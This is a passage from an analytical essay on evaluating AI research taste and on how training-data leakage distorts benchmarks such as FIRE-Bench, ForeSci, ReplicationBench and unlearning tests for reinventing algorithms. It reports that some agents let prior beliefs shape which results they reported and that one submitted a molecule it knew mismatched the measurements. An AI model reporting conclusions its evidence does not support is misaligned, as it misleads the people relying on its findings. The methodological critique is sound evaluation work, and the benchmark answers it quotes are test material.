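The case against relying on learned regularities is that research changes the conditions in which they held, and successful rules become obsolete partly because people act on them. For example, "try Muon" was a valuable rule while few people used Muon. Once every baseline includes Muon, the rule no longer helps anyone improve on the baseline, even though it was correct.

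Taste is in this respect like a stock of equipment that wears out and needs replacing. If it loses a share d of its value each year and new experience adds an amount g, then

next year's stock = (1 − d) × this year's stock + g

Over time the stock approaches g/d, the yearly gain divided by the fraction lost each year, regardless of where it started. Suppose a model has a stock of 100 units after reading the whole literature, loses 20 percent a year and gains 10 units a year from new experiments. It will have about 66 units after five years and eventually settle at 50. Without new experiments it would have only 33 after five years. Reading everything gives a model a large advantage at the start, but later its taste depends on how quickly it learns from new results.

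These numbers are invented. Some rules stay useful much longer than others. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the strongest human experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. The experts' habit should remain useful whichever optimizer is popular.

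Even so, a good record on familiar problems may reveal little about research that needs something new. Jaffe and Sherburn's results support this caution. They classified 540 solutions from 18 models and about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs, and found no new structural component in any of them. They warn that progress may slow if it comes to depend on new ideas of this kind.

Neither side would count remembering outcomes as taste. They disagree about how far learned rules generalize, which a test could measure. I find it most useful to treat taste as having a range. A model can be good at judging next month's optimizers but poor at judging research in fields that don't exist yet.

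### Citations and later papers as the answer key

One easy way to test research taste is to collect papers on one subject, remove their results and ask a model which of two ideas gained citations faster. But each citation comes from a later text that mentions the idea, so if the citations date from before the model's training cutoff, its training data probably contains more about the highly cited idea. The model can then do well by choosing whichever idea seems more familiar, without remembering any results or judging either idea. Counting only citations from after the cutoff would reduce the problem, though papers with many early citations tend to keep gaining them.

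Jiang (2026), in *HINDSIGHT*, also uses citations, but asks the model to come up with the ideas. A system based on Llama 3.3 proposed 200 ideas on ten AI topics. For half of them it could retrieve papers from before June 2023, and for the other half it had only the name of the topic. Jiang then compared the ideas with 27,589 papers published between June 2023 and December 2025. An idea's score is that of the highest-scoring paper that closely resembles it, where

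paper's score = 0.6 × citations (scaled from 0 to 1) + 0.4 if it appeared at a leading conference

An idea that resembles no paper scores zero.

Llama 3.3's knowledge cutoff is December 2023, six months after the start of the 30-month period it is supposed to predict. The model may therefore have been trained on papers from those six months, and restricting its searches to older papers doesn't prevent this. Jiang calls the six months a safety margin against leakage, but a safety margin would require the cutoff to fall before the period begins.

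The overlap probably matters more than its length suggests, because papers from 2023 have had the longest time to gain citations and a single good match determines an idea's score. Jiang's main example of a successful prediction is an idea for controlling image generators that matched IP-Adapter, a paper with 1,397 citations. IP-Adapter appeared in August 2023, so Llama 3.3's training data could have included it, and the match is therefore not evidence that the model predicted later research.

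Ideas that drew on retrieved papers scored 0.297 on average, and the others scored 0.119. The same model produced both sets, so leaked knowledge was available for both. Retrieval may have helped for legitimate reasons, or an older paper may have led the model to recall a follow-up from its training data. Jiang could check by dropping every paper from before January 2024 and seeing whether the difference remains.

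Even without the overlap, an idea would not need to be very precise to score well. The median score with retrieval was 0.403, which almost certainly means a match with a conference paper that had few citations. These ideas also matched nine papers each on average, so proposing something in a popular direction may be enough to score well. Ideas that another language model rated as more novel tended to score lower. Jiang concludes that language models overrate ideas that merely sound novel, but acknowledges that the measure can undervalue original ideas because it gives higher scores to ideas that resemble published work.

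### Tests with dated literature

*IdeaTaste* gives agents the literature up to the end of 2025 and compares their proposals with papers from 2026. It breaks each idea into five parts, including the problem, the approach and the research plan, and gives more weight to parts that rarely match. The human level is how well the 2026 papers match one another, and the six models averaged 18 percent of it.

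The two models whose training data ends before 2026 reached about 26 percent, and the four later ones 14 percent. If training on the 2026 papers had helped much, the later models should have done better. But most of the older models' lead comes from one of them, Llama 4 Scout. When agents could read one another's proposals, the other older model, Claude Haiku 4.5, matched between 1.8 and 3.2 percent of the human ideas, depending on the field, while Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of the later models, matched between 1.9 and 3.9 percent.

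Llama 4 Scout's proposals also received the lowest ratings from human reviewers, at 22.5 out of 100 compared with 49.5 for the human papers. In machine learning systems, the proposals matched about 20 percent of the papers' motivations but only about 1 percent of their approaches. The model's lead may therefore reflect broad, generic proposals rather than good taste. The comparison shows no sign that leakage raised the scores, but other differences between the models could be hiding a moderate effect.

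Leakage can affect the human reviewers too. They rated the human papers' chances of success at 70.7 out of 100 and the AI proposals' at 50.4, without being told which was which. Some of them may have heard that a method in one of the 2026 papers worked, but they could not have heard that about an untested AI proposal.

In *ForeSci*, Tian, Yin and colleagues (2026) ask models to decide, for example, which research direction will gain momentum over the next three or six months. They built 500 tasks with cutoffs from 30 September 2025 onwards and, correctly, used only models whose stated knowledge cutoffs are earlier. They also searched 5,000 answers from GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 for names that became known only later, and judged that none of the 117 possible cases was a leak. Such a search can catch recall of a named method, but a model that knows only which direction succeeded might never mention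 a name.

Models without access to the literature did almost as well as agents that could search it. The four models alone scored between 0.586 and 0.634 out of 1 on agreement with later developments, and the best agent for each model scored between 0.01 and 0.07 higher. Most of the useful information must therefore have come from the models' training or from the questions. If the stated training cutoffs are accurate, the models were applying general patterns rather than remembering outcomes.

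Tian and colleagues chose developments that a well-informed reader could have inferred from earlier papers, which excludes discoveries that surprised everyone. This makes the test fair, but it also favours models that predict existing trends will continue. ForeSci can therefore show that research taste holds a few months ahead while trends continue, but not that it would hold if a trend broke.

In *Reconstruction*, each model made five guesses at each paper's idea from its reference list. Across 643 papers in six sciences, the best single model, Claude Opus 4.8, was right in 13.3 percent of its guesses. When four models reviewed one another's guesses and selected the best, the figure rose to 36.0 percent.

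The benchmark also compares papers that were public by 22 March 2026, the latest cutoff among its models, with later ones. Single models did 2.7 percentage points better on the earlier papers on average, and the group of four did 8.5 points better. *Reconstruction* warns against attributing these gaps to memorisation, because the two sets differ in their papers and mix of fields. Still, the group matched 31.1 percent on the later papers, so memory of the papers cannot account for most of its success.

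A paper's reference list hints at its idea, because the authors chose the references after settling on that idea. The list often includes the methods they combined and the competing methods they tried to beat. A researcher working on the problem beforehand would have had to pick those papers out of thousands. A model given the list can recover the idea of a paper it has never seen, even if it lacks the research taste to find that idea unaided.

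### Experts' preferences

Evaluators can avoid using published outcomes by asking experts which proposals they prefer. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) did this for AI safety in *TASTE*, because no simple score shows whether a safety project was worthwhile. They worked in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

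Experts often disagree about proposals, so Baig and colleagues kept only judgments that the experts felt strongly confident about. Together with the discussions, this raised the estimated agreement between experts from 53 to 68 percent. Keeping only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points raised it to 77 percent and left 92 pairs. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the experts on 60 percent of these. Because there were so few pairs, the 95 percent interval is about 50 to 70 percent. The model may therefore have done no better than chance, but it probably agreed with the experts less often than they agreed with one another.

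The proposals were new, so no model could have remembered how the projects turned out. Directional knowledge could still have helped, since both models and experts have read about which kinds of safety research succeeded, but any help was small. Models predict the results of machine learning experiments considerably better than chance, but that ability may not extend to proposals like these.

The experts' preferences may also be wrong. Two researchers who have read the same papers can agree because they follow the same fashion, and a model that follows it too would score well. The test measures whether a model shares experts' taste, and only later results could show whether that taste is good.

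In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) made 80 pairs of possible next steps from 19 recent machine learning papers and recorded whether models preferred the step the paper's authors had proposed. For some pairs, models consistently preferred the other step, and several models shared some of these preferences. This could be because the models trained on the same literature or because they reason in similar ways. The test does not treat the human choices as correct or try to establish whose choice was better.

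### Separating taste from remembered outcomes

A test can show whether a model relies on memory if it includes questions from before and after the model's cutoff and scores the answers against real results. A model that relies on memory should do much worse immediately after the cutoff. One that relies on regularities should decline gradually as the field changes, and one that reasons well should stay accurate for longer.

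Large drops in accuracy are easy to detect. A test needs only about 36 questions on each side of the cutoff to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 80 to 50 percent. Detecting a fall from 80 to 70 percent takes about 290 on each side, far more than most of these benchmarks contain. Later questions may also be harder, as the *Reconstruction* comparison illustrates. Testing a second model with a later cutoff, ideally one of similar ability, on the same questions would help separate difficulty from memory.

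ForeSci has suitable dates for this test and rewards agreement with later developments, though only predictable ones. *IdeaTaste* can become a stronger test over time, because its leaderboard will compare proposals written now with papers that don't exist yet. It will still reward proposals for resembling what researchers publish, not for succeeding. HINDSIGHT could also be suitable if Jiang moved the start of its period past the model's cutoff. Expert preferences cannot answer the question unless somebody carries out the proposals.

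Jaffe and Sherburn's test comes closest, because it scores choices by the results of new experiments. They keep the tasks private and require that nobody can get a high score just by transferring a solution from a similar problem. They measure how much computing power a model needs to match the best human expert's score. Claude Opus 5.5 matched it with 2.3 times less computing power (95 percent interval 1.15 to 4.37).

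Remembered outcomes are unlikely to explain that result. It is good evidence that the model's taste extends to new problems solvable with known components. It can't show whether the model applied learned rules or reasoned afresh. The tasks also give quick, clear feedback on a single graphics processor, so the result doesn't show how well the same taste would work in slower, less orderly research.

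## Why date cutoffs and text-overlap checks can miss this leakage

Tests that use dated questions work only if the model learned nothing about the answers in training. Most contamination checks test for recall, so a model that has only directional knowledge can pass them.

### Checks on the training text

The simplest check searches the training data for word sequences from the test, such as any 13 words in a row. It catches copied questions, answers and code. Outsiders can rarely use it because most developers keep their training data private.

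The text-overlap check also misses paraphrased findings. For example, a blog post might advise readers to put key documents at the start or end of a long input. The post might share no long word sequence with the target of FIRE-Bench's task on long inputs, but a model trained on it would still predict the U-shaped curve.

*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) explains why such leaks are common. Backtesting means testing a model's forecasts on past events. The event that settles a question also leads people to write about its consequences, and a model can learn the answer from that writing. In machine learning, the event is a successful experiment, and the writing includes every later paper, tutorial and program that adopts the method.

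Membership inference, a second kind of check, tests whether a model was trained on a particular text. It usually measures how well the model predicts the text's words, since a model should predict a text from its training data better than a similar new one. Zhang and Stadie cite research showing that these tests do little better than chance on the huge datasets used in pretraining. Some of the tests had seemed to work only because the texts used in training came from a different period than the texts left out.

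Even a perfect membership test would show only whether a model was trained on the specific text tested. An evaluator could prove that a model was never trained on the original description of Muon and still not know whether it was trained on any of the many later texts that mention Muon.

### Blocking web access

Cutting off the internet stops an agent from looking up the answer during a test. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* reports that when Google's Gemini Deep Research had web access, it opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 medical exam questions. But it scored 99 percent with web access and 97 percent without, so the leakage, though frequent, did not raise its score much. On harder biology and chemistry questions, the study estimates that leakage raised another agent's score by up to 4 percent.

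Restricting an agent to reputable sources is less reliable. Valyu, an agent that seems to search curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, found no leaked answers to the same 100 questions, but its leakage rate was 78 percent on a test built from PubMed articles.

The study detects pages that reveal a question's context by looking for long strings of text shared with the question. Like other overlap checks, this can miss a page that reports a method's success in different words, because the page looks like ordinary research. Pages that gave only the context did not consistently help the agents, but these were exam questions. A page that names a successful method might help much more in a research task.

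Wang and colleagues did not block web access in FIRE-Bench, partly because they could not block individual sites for commercial agents. They checked the agents' logs and saw no attempts to find the original papers. But even a complete block would not remove what a model learned in training, as the familiar ideas in Prime Intellect's offline speedrun tests suggest.

### Answering without experiments

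A prior-only baseline tests what the model already knows. *ReplicationBench* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) used one to check its benchmark of 111 tasks from 20 astrophysics papers. An agent receives the data and the paper with the relevant results masked, and has to reproduce the numbers. In one task, it must count the stars in a catalogue that meet four criteria (the answer is 864,268).

In the baseline, the agents could not run code but still had to answer every task. An agent that gave the right star count this way had almost certainly remembered it. The seven models answered between 1.8 and 8.3 percent of the tasks correctly.

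Ye and colleagues conclude that leakage is not a concern in their set-up, though they warn that the baseline does not give a strict upper limit. The rates are less reassuring when compared with the full scores, which were also low. OpenAI's o3 scored 16 percent with code and about 8 percent without it, so guessing could account for up to half its score. GPT-5 scored 18 percent with code and about 2 percent without it. Some of the correct guesses may have come from reasoning about the paper instead of memory. A model might also have solved the same tasks properly if it could run code.

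The baseline reveals when an agent can guess the answer, but not when it knows where to search. Suppose again that one of 32 ideas works and that a reliable test shows which, but the agent has time to test only four. An agent with no leads has a 12.5 percent chance of finding the right idea, while one that knows the answer is among four optimizers is certain to find it. If the task asks for the exact reduction in training time, both agents will probably score zero without running code, so the baseline would show no difference between them, even though their success rates with code differ by 87.5 percentage points.

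This is a minor problem for ReplicationBench, which gives its agents the method. It would matter much more in a rediscovery benchmark that used the same check. A prior-only baseline would be more useful in FIRE-Bench, because many of its targets are patterns rather than exact numbers. A model that had read about the dip in the middle could state it without running anything, and the baseline's F1 score would reflect this. Wang and colleagues instead compared scores before and after the models' knowledge cutoffs.

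### FIRE-Bench before and after the cutoff

Older papers may be easier as well as more familiar, so Wang and colleagues first sorted their 30 tasks by difficulty. They rated how many stages each study needs, how carefully it must rule out other explanations, and how complex the analysis is. The table shows the average F1 scores of GPT-5 in OpenHands, an open-source agent system, with the number of tasks in brackets.

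| Difficulty | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 62.3 (6) | 61.6 (1) | 0.7 |
| Medium | 44.5 (7) | 23.1 (6) | 21.4 |
| Hard | 22.6 (5) | 31.0 (5) | −8.4 |

They found no consistent advantage for the older papers, which they describe as the absence of a strong signal of contamination rather than proof that there was none. But GPT-5 scored almost twice as high on the older medium tasks as on the newer ones, a difference that deserves a closer look.

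The scores in the two medium groups have standard deviations of 15.1 and 23.8 points. These appear to describe how much the tasks' average scores differ, calculated by dividing by the number of tasks. Assume that the tasks are independent random samples from two larger sets of medium tasks, and that the averages roughly follow a normal distribution. The standard error of the difference is then

√(15.1²/(7 − 1) + 23.8²/(6 − 1)) = √(38.0 + 113.3) ≈ 12.3 points

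With so few tasks, a 95 percent confidence interval extends about 2.3 standard errors in each direction, from about −7 to 50 points. The data are therefore compatible with anything from no effect to a 40-point effect, which would account for nearly the whole score on the older tasks.

Even this wide interval may be too narrow, because the researchers picked the papers by hand and one newer task, on which GPT-5 scored 73.3, strongly affects the result. The comparison counts 13 medium and 10 hard tasks, but the published difficulty ratings list 12 and 11. Regrouping GPT-5's scores by the published ratings reduces the medium difference to about 15 points and the hard difference to less than 1. When Wang and colleagues added ten tasks from other areas of machine learning, the medium difference fell to 6.9 points.

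A benchmark with scores this variable would need about 70 tasks on each side of the cutoff, all of similar difficulty, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10-point effect. FIRE-Bench has 40 tasks that agents have attempted and another 60 papers ready to be turned into tasks, so even all 100 would be too few.

The way a benchmark words its questions can also hide a drop in performance after a model's cutoff. *Test of Time* (2025) used a language model to write questions about research papers and found that eight leading models did no worse on papers from after their cutoffs. The drop appeared when it used fill-in-the-blank questions made from the same papers. Wang and colleagues used GPT-5 Pro to extract FIRE-Bench's research questions, which could have hidden a drop there too. However, FIRE-Bench's agents run experiments instead of answering from memory, and nobody has tested whether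 the effect occurs in that kind of task.

### Why a larger sample would not settle it

More tasks would make the comparison more precise, but any difference could still have causes other than leakage. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models on forecasting questions whose answers became known at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none of the models could have seen the outcomes. Four of the five still did better on the earlier half of the questions, which would count as a sign of leakage under a standard check.

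They attribute this to recency. A model has more information about the world around its cutoff than about the world a year later, and using that information is legitimate. The same would apply to research tasks, where an agent may do worse on a recent paper because it has never used the software the experiment needs, rather than because it lacks the answer.

Equal scores before and after the cutoff do not prove that a test is free of leakage either. If a model would score 10 points higher on the newer tasks without leakage, and leakage adds 10 points on the older ones, the two averages will be the same. Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone cannot separate these two effects, even with unlimited questions. If leakage never lowers scores and affects only questions from before the cutoff, it could account for none of the earlier score, all of it, or anything in between, which for GPT-5 on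 the older medium tasks means 0 to 44.5 points.

They also show that partial knowledge can have a large effect. Suppose a model moves its forecast a fraction w of the way from its honest estimate towards the true outcome. The remaining error is 1 − w times the original, so the squared error is (1 − w)² times the original. The share of squared error that the leak removes is

1 − (1 − w)² = w(2 − w)

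A model that moves halfway to the true value removes 75 percent of the squared error, and one that moves 30 percent of the way removes 51 percent. The formula doesn't apply to F1 scores, but the result is similar to that of the search among 32 ideas, where a vague lead made most of the trials unnecessary.

Zhang and Stadie checked the effect by training two copies of a model on nearly identical documents, except that only one copy's documents included the outcomes of past events. That copy's advantage was close to zero on questions with no such documents and grew steadily with the number of documents about a question.

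Their main remedy is to look for a sudden drop exactly at the cutoff, because the effect of recency should fade gradually. They found such a drop for GPT-5.5 when they compared its answers with forecasts that related models had made before the outcomes were known. A comparison with models from other companies showed no significant drop. The method requires many questions close to the cutoff and a known cutoff date.

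### Why cutoffs are blurred

A model can have more than one cutoff. *FinCutBench* (2026), which tests models' knowledge of dated financial information, notes that Anthropic describes Claude Haiku 4.5's knowledge as reliable up to February 2025 but its training data as running to July 2025. The benchmark's own measurement also gave February. A model may therefore have read a little about results from the five months in between, which could be enough for directional knowledge. An evaluator who wants clean tasks should use the later date.

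The cutoff dates that developers state can also be wrong. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that they can differ from measured cutoffs by months or years, and that one model can have several partial cutoffs because different phases of training add different knowledge.

A stated cutoff can also be later than the model's actual one. The Allen Institute for AI's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025) describes research that measured how well a model predicted versions of the same documents from different dates. On many topics, the model's knowledge ended well before its stated cutoff, partly because recent web collections contain many outdated pages.

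An inaccurate training cutoff makes it harder to detect leakage when comparing tasks from before and after that date. If the model knows little about the months before its stated cutoff, some of the earlier tasks are clean. If its training data runs past the cutoff, some of the later tasks are contaminated. Both errors shrink the difference between the two groups that the check is meant to find.

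The date of a discovery is also unclear. Nobody can report an election result before the election takes place, and Zhang and Stadie's method relies on this. But a research finding exists before its official publication, and may already have been shared through talks, code or a preprint (an early version of the paper).

FIRE-Bench seems to have counted some papers as newer than a model's training cutoff even though their preprints were older. OpenAI's o4-mini averaged 58.9 on two easy tasks from before its June 2024 cutoff and 42.1 on five from after it. Judging by the scores on individual tasks, the "after" group includes a paper on how language models' errors snowball, which appeared at a conference in July 2024 but had a preprint in May 2023. Two other papers in the group had preprints in February 2024. Moving all three to the "before" group changes the averages to about 53 before the cutoff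 and 32 after it.

Two of the hard tasks have the same problem. With preprint dates and the published difficulty ratings, o4-mini averages about 27 on the older hard tasks and 19 on the newer ones, instead of 15.4 and 24.8. These groups are much too small to show leakage, but the corrections remove the best evidence against it, which was that both models did better on the newer hard tasks. After the corrections, o4-mini does worse on the newer hard tasks than on the older ones, and GPT-5 does about the same on both.

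### Whether running the experiment prevents leakage

Wang and colleagues also defend their benchmark by arguing that agents must still run the experiment. This requirement can stop an agent from copying the answer, but only if someone checks its logs as well as its conclusions.

Knowing the answer can still affect which experiment an agent runs. An agent that expects accuracy to follow a U-shaped curve will test with the information at the start, middle and end of the input. An agent that doesn't expect this might compare only the start and the middle, and conclude that accuracy falls as the information moves further back.

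Such knowledge can also affect which results an agent believes. In one run, an agent tested GPT-3.5 with 20 documents. Accuracy was 53.4 percent when the relevant document was near the start, 42.7 percent when it was in the middle and 45.1 percent when it was near the end. Accuracy was clearly highest near the start, but the difference between the middle and the end could easily have been chance. The agent noted this but still reported a mild recovery at the end. In their error analysis, Wang and colleagues count another conclusion, which mentioned only the decline, as a failure to notice the slight recovery.

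Suppose the published finding consists of three claims: accuracy is high at the start, low in the middle and high at the end. An agent that reports only the first two has made no false claims but has found two thirds of the published ones, so its F1 score is

2 × 1 × ⅔ / (1 + ⅔) = 0.8, or 80 out of 100

An agent that also reports the recovery scores 100. If two agents have the same weak evidence, the one that already knows about the curve has more reason to report the recovery and can gain 20 points by doing so.

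Experiments in other fields suggest that agents' prior beliefs affect how they interpret data. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (Yang, 2026) gave agents identical numbers framed as different questions about medicine, elections and world politics. The agents were more likely to confirm a claim they already considered likely. The framing also led some agents to search more extensively or choose a different analysis.

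*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) found that Claude models could answer 83 percent of a set of scientific questions without seeing the data. Seeing the data raised this by only 12 percentage points. When the researchers altered the data to support the opposite conclusion, agents followed the new evidence in 58 percent of runs. This rose to 93 percent when the researchers also hid the gene names. Hiding the names also removes other useful clues, so prior beliefs may not explain the whole change.

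Agents can also ignore their own results. In a chemistry example from *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), an agent noticed that its proposed molecule did not match the measurements but submitted it anyway.

Wang and colleagues still have good evidence against widespread copying. About two thirds of the false claims that GPT-5 made in OpenHands contradicted the published finding. In the task on racial bias, one agent reported finding no significant differences between groups, although the original paper had reported bias. Agents that simply repeated what they remembered would not make such mistakes so often. But these contradictions do not show how often prior knowledge helped in the runs where the agents were right.

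## Models that have forgotten or never seen the discovery

Evaluators can test a model that doesn't know about the discovery, instead of checking whether a given model does. One way to get such a model is unlearning, which is further training meant to remove chosen knowledge while keeping the model's other abilities. Another is to train only on text from before the discovery.

### Removing a result and everything that gives it away

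Developers mostly use unlearning to protect privacy and copyright or to remove dangerous knowledge. Yang (2025), in *Unlearning as Ablation*, proposed using it to test whether a model can make discoveries. The evaluator picks a result, such as a theorem, and removes it along with its "forget-closure", which includes paraphrases of the result, intermediate steps that imply it, and longer chains of facts from which a model could derive it. The model then has to derive the result again using basic axioms and tools, and the evaluator checks its answer with a proof checker or a hidden set of tests.

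Yang would first check that the knowledge is really gone. The evaluator would ask about the result in different words, look for traces of it in the model's internal activity, and fine-tune the model briefly to see whether the knowledge comes back.

Yang reports no experiments and leaves open where the forget-closure should end. Any result that follows from the permitted axioms does so through a chain of steps, and each step is a clue to the result. If the evaluator removes too few steps, the model keeps a clue, but removing too many may cost it skills that an inventor would have had. Yang calls the test falsifiable, but a sceptic can blame any success on incomplete removal, and a supporter can blame any failure on excessive removal. Yang would also test the model on unrelated benchmarks, which would catch general damage but could miss the loss of a closely related skill.

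### Twenty forgotten algorithms

Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, tested the idea on 20 classic algorithms, including Dijkstra's method for finding the shortest route through a network. (They are a different team from the one that built the speedrun benchmark.) They made three small models forget the algorithms one at a time, so each copy of a model had lost only one.

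In the first of two unlearning stages, the researchers fine-tuned the model on about 3,000 examples of answers that showed no knowledge of the algorithm. To create these, they replaced the algorithm's name in a question with a random string, recorded the model's answer to the unfamiliar name, and put the real name back.

The second stage was reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to give answers that earn a reward. The model wrote 16 answers to each of 40 to 60 questions about the algorithm or the problem it solves. Another model gave an answer a reward of 1 if it was readable and revealed nothing about the algorithm, and 0 otherwise. The training then used each answer's advantage:

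advantage = (reward − average reward of the 16 answers) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

If four of the 16 answers earn the reward, those four have an advantage of about 1.7 and the others about −0.6, so the model shifts towards answers like the four. If all 16 earn nothing, the model learns nothing. The first stage was necessary because, without it, the model's answers would nearly always reveal its knowledge and earn no reward.

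The researchers also made each answer begin as if the model remembered the algorithm, so that the model could not succeed just by opening with a refusal. Throughout this stage, they also trained it on ordinary programming and mathematics to preserve its other skills. In later checks, an average of 90 to 96 percent of the three models' answers contained nothing about the forgotten algorithm.

Each model then had to solve a programming task within a time limit that ruled out the common slower methods. It could run code and submit solutions for up to 20 rounds. After each failure, a second copy of the model explained what had gone wrong without giving the solution. Zhao and colleagues ran 128 trials for each algorithm at each of three hint levels, and checked the accepted programs by hand.

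For example, the general hint for Strassen's algorithm, a fast way to multiply matrices (grids of numbers), is to split each matrix into quadrants and use fewer than eight smaller multiplications. The step-by-step hint lists the seven multiplications and how to combine them.

The table shows the percentage of successful trials, averaged over the 20 algorithms.

| Model | Before unlearning, no hint | After unlearning, no hint | After, general hint | After, step-by-step hint |
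|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 80.7 | 30.1 | 38.8 | 72.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 38.0 | 6.6 | 13.3 | 46.6 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 80.3 | 35.2 | 40.5 | 73.2 |

Without hints, the models between them recovered 11 of the 20 algorithms, which tended to be the simpler ones. On a programming website's difficulty scale, they recovered 11 of the 12 algorithms at levels 2 and 3, but none of the six at levels 4 to 7.

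The general hint is the closest of these to directional knowledge, and it provided only 14 to 21 percent of the gain from the step-by-step hint. The earlier example, in which knowing the right kind of idea saved most of the trials, assumed a ready list of 32 candidate ideas. An agent choosing among published optimizers has such a list, but a model trying to invent Strassen's algorithm has to come up with the seven multiplications itself. Directional knowledge probably helps less when a model has to invent the method than when it only has to pick it from a list.

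The general hints also differ in how much they reveal. The one for Dijkstra's algorithm is to go to the nearest unvisited point each time and update the distances to its neighbours, which is nearly the whole method.

Feedback helped the models persist but did not lead them to new ideas. Without it, their answers became shorter from round to round and they sometimes gave up. Qwen3-4B-Thinking succeeded in 20.5 percent of trials without feedback, 30.1 percent with feedback from a copy of itself and 36.6 percent with feedback from a stronger model, but it recovered ten algorithms in each case.

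### Banning the name

Zhao and colleagues also tried a much simpler intervention on four models that had not undergone unlearning. As each model wrote, they gave zero probability to the word fragments that begin the algorithm's name. The model kept all its knowledge but could not write the name, even in its reasoning. Each model's average success rate fell by between 18 and 31 percentage points, with a mean drop of 23.2.

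The researchers conclude that models use a method's name to retrieve the method, and some of their examples fit this well. The Stoer–Wagner algorithm finds the set of links with the lowest total weight whose removal splits a network in two. Qwen3-4B-Thinking solved 69.5 percent of trials on this algorithm before its name was banned and none afterward. In one trial with the name banned, the model only looked for the lowest-weight set of links that would cut off a single point.

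Part of the drop may have another cause, because the ban covered more than the name. For Dijkstra's algorithm, it blocked 42 fragments in Qwen3-4B-Thinking. They included "Success" and "War", which begin the names of other algorithms, and the single letter "d", which can begin "dijkstra" but also other words. Without a separate "d", a model might also struggle to write a program about distances. With the bans in place, the models' scores fell by 3.7 points on a general programming test and 6.0 on a mathematics test. These losses are much smaller than the 23.2-point drop, but the blocked fragments may matter more in the tasks themselves. Banning an equal number of unrelated fragments would show how much of the drop this explains.

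### Forgetting too little or too much

If some knowledge survives unlearning, the test overstates the model's ability to invent. Checks on Qwen3-4B-Thinking still detected knowledge of Dijkstra's algorithm 28 percent of the time, so its 55.5 percent success rate on that task is weak evidence of reinvention. A check that finds nothing isn't conclusive either. The checks detected no knowledge of Kadane's algorithm, which finds the run of consecutive numbers with the largest sum, yet the same model then recovered it in 96.1 percent of trials. The algorithm is simple enough to reinvent, but the model may also have retained it in a form that questions about the concept don't detect.

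Unlearning can also damage the skills needed to find the answer. Under the grading instructions for Dijkstra's algorithm, the model gets no reward if it correctly states the core mechanism, even when "presented as a fresh derivation". The training therefore penalises the reasoning that the later test is meant to measure. Zhao and colleagues tried to limit this problem by leaving the programming tasks out of the unlearning data.

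They also argue that the models must have kept most of their programming skill, because the step-by-step hints restored most of their performance. This holds on average but not for every algorithm. The table shows Gemma-4-12B's success rates, in percent, for the nine algorithms that no model recovered without a hint.

| Algorithm and task | Before unlearning, no hint | Before, step-by-step hint | After, general hint | After, step-by-step hint |
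|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore vote: find the item that fills over half a list | 95.3 | 85.9 | 3.1 | 87.5 |
| KMP: find a word in a text | 89.1 | 93.8 | 3.1 | 85.9 |
| Strassen: multiply matrices | 60.9 | 62.5 | 0 | 88.3 |
| Pollard's rho: factor a number | 88.3 | 90.6 | 0 | 68.8 |
| Inverse Burrows–Wheeler: restore a rearranged text | 21.1 | 57.8 | 0 | 48.4 |
| Hungarian: assign workers to jobs at the lowest cost | 82.0 | 78.9 | 0 | 17.2 |
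| Manacher: find the longest palindrome | 94.5 | 93.8 | 25.0 | 15.6 |
| Hierholzer: use every road in a network once | 53.9 | 71.1 | 0 | 13.3 |
| Stoer–Wagner: find the cheapest cut | 93.0 | 93.0 | 9.4 | 6.2 |

The first three rows are the clearest evidence that Gemma lacked the idea. Moore's method keeps one candidate and a counter that goes up when the next item matches the candidate and down when it doesn't. Gemma could implement this easily when given the instructions, but almost never produced it without them.

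In the last four rows, Gemma usually failed even with the procedure written out, although it had succeeded with the same instructions before unlearning. Unlearning may have damaged its ability to carry out these algorithms, or the original model may have relied more on memory than on the instructions. Either way, its failures without a hint are weak evidence of whether it could have invented the algorithms.

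The damage sometimes spread to other abilities. After Gemma forgot the inverse Burrows–Wheeler transform, its score on the mathematics test fell from 82.2 to 45.6. In other cases the model improved, and its success rate on the Dijkstra task rose from 52.3 percent before unlearning to 88.3 percent after. Losing the algorithm can hardly have helped, so the extra training must have changed something else, perhaps how the model approached the task. Zhao and colleagues ran the unlearning only once for each model and algorithm, so they can't tell how much such results vary by chance.

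They treat the success rate after unlearning as an approximate upper limit on the model's ability to invent. It would be a true upper limit only if unlearning did not otherwise damage the model.

### A stated running time is a clue

Even the prompts without hints specify a running time for the algorithm, so the model can infer that such an algorithm exists. The original inventors did not know this in advance. The running time can also reveal more than the algorithm's existence.

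For Strassen's algorithm, the prompt asks for a running time that grows in proportion to n^(log₂ 7), where n is the number of rows. If a method multiplies two matrices by means of a multiplications of quadrants, and keeps splitting the quadrants in the same way, it needs

a^(log₂ n) = n^(log₂ a)

multiplications of single numbers. The ordinary method has a = 8, which gives n³. An exponent of log₂ 7 therefore suggests that seven multiplications are enough. This is more specific than the general hint, which says only that the number should be below eight. No model found the algorithm with either clue, so the failure is more convincing than it would be if the prompt had revealed nothing.

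The clue seemed to help in a successful run on Dijkstra's algorithm. Qwen3-4B-Thinking inferred from the stated limit that it had enough time to scan all the remaining points at every step, and built its solution around such a scan. In another run, the clue didn't help because the model treated the stated limit as a possible mistake and kept submitting a method that was too slow.

Evaluators could avoid giving the clue by asking the model for the fastest algorithm it can find and measuring how the algorithm's running time grows with input size. Some models would then settle for a slower method, as the original inventors could have done.

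### Hiding the familiar terms

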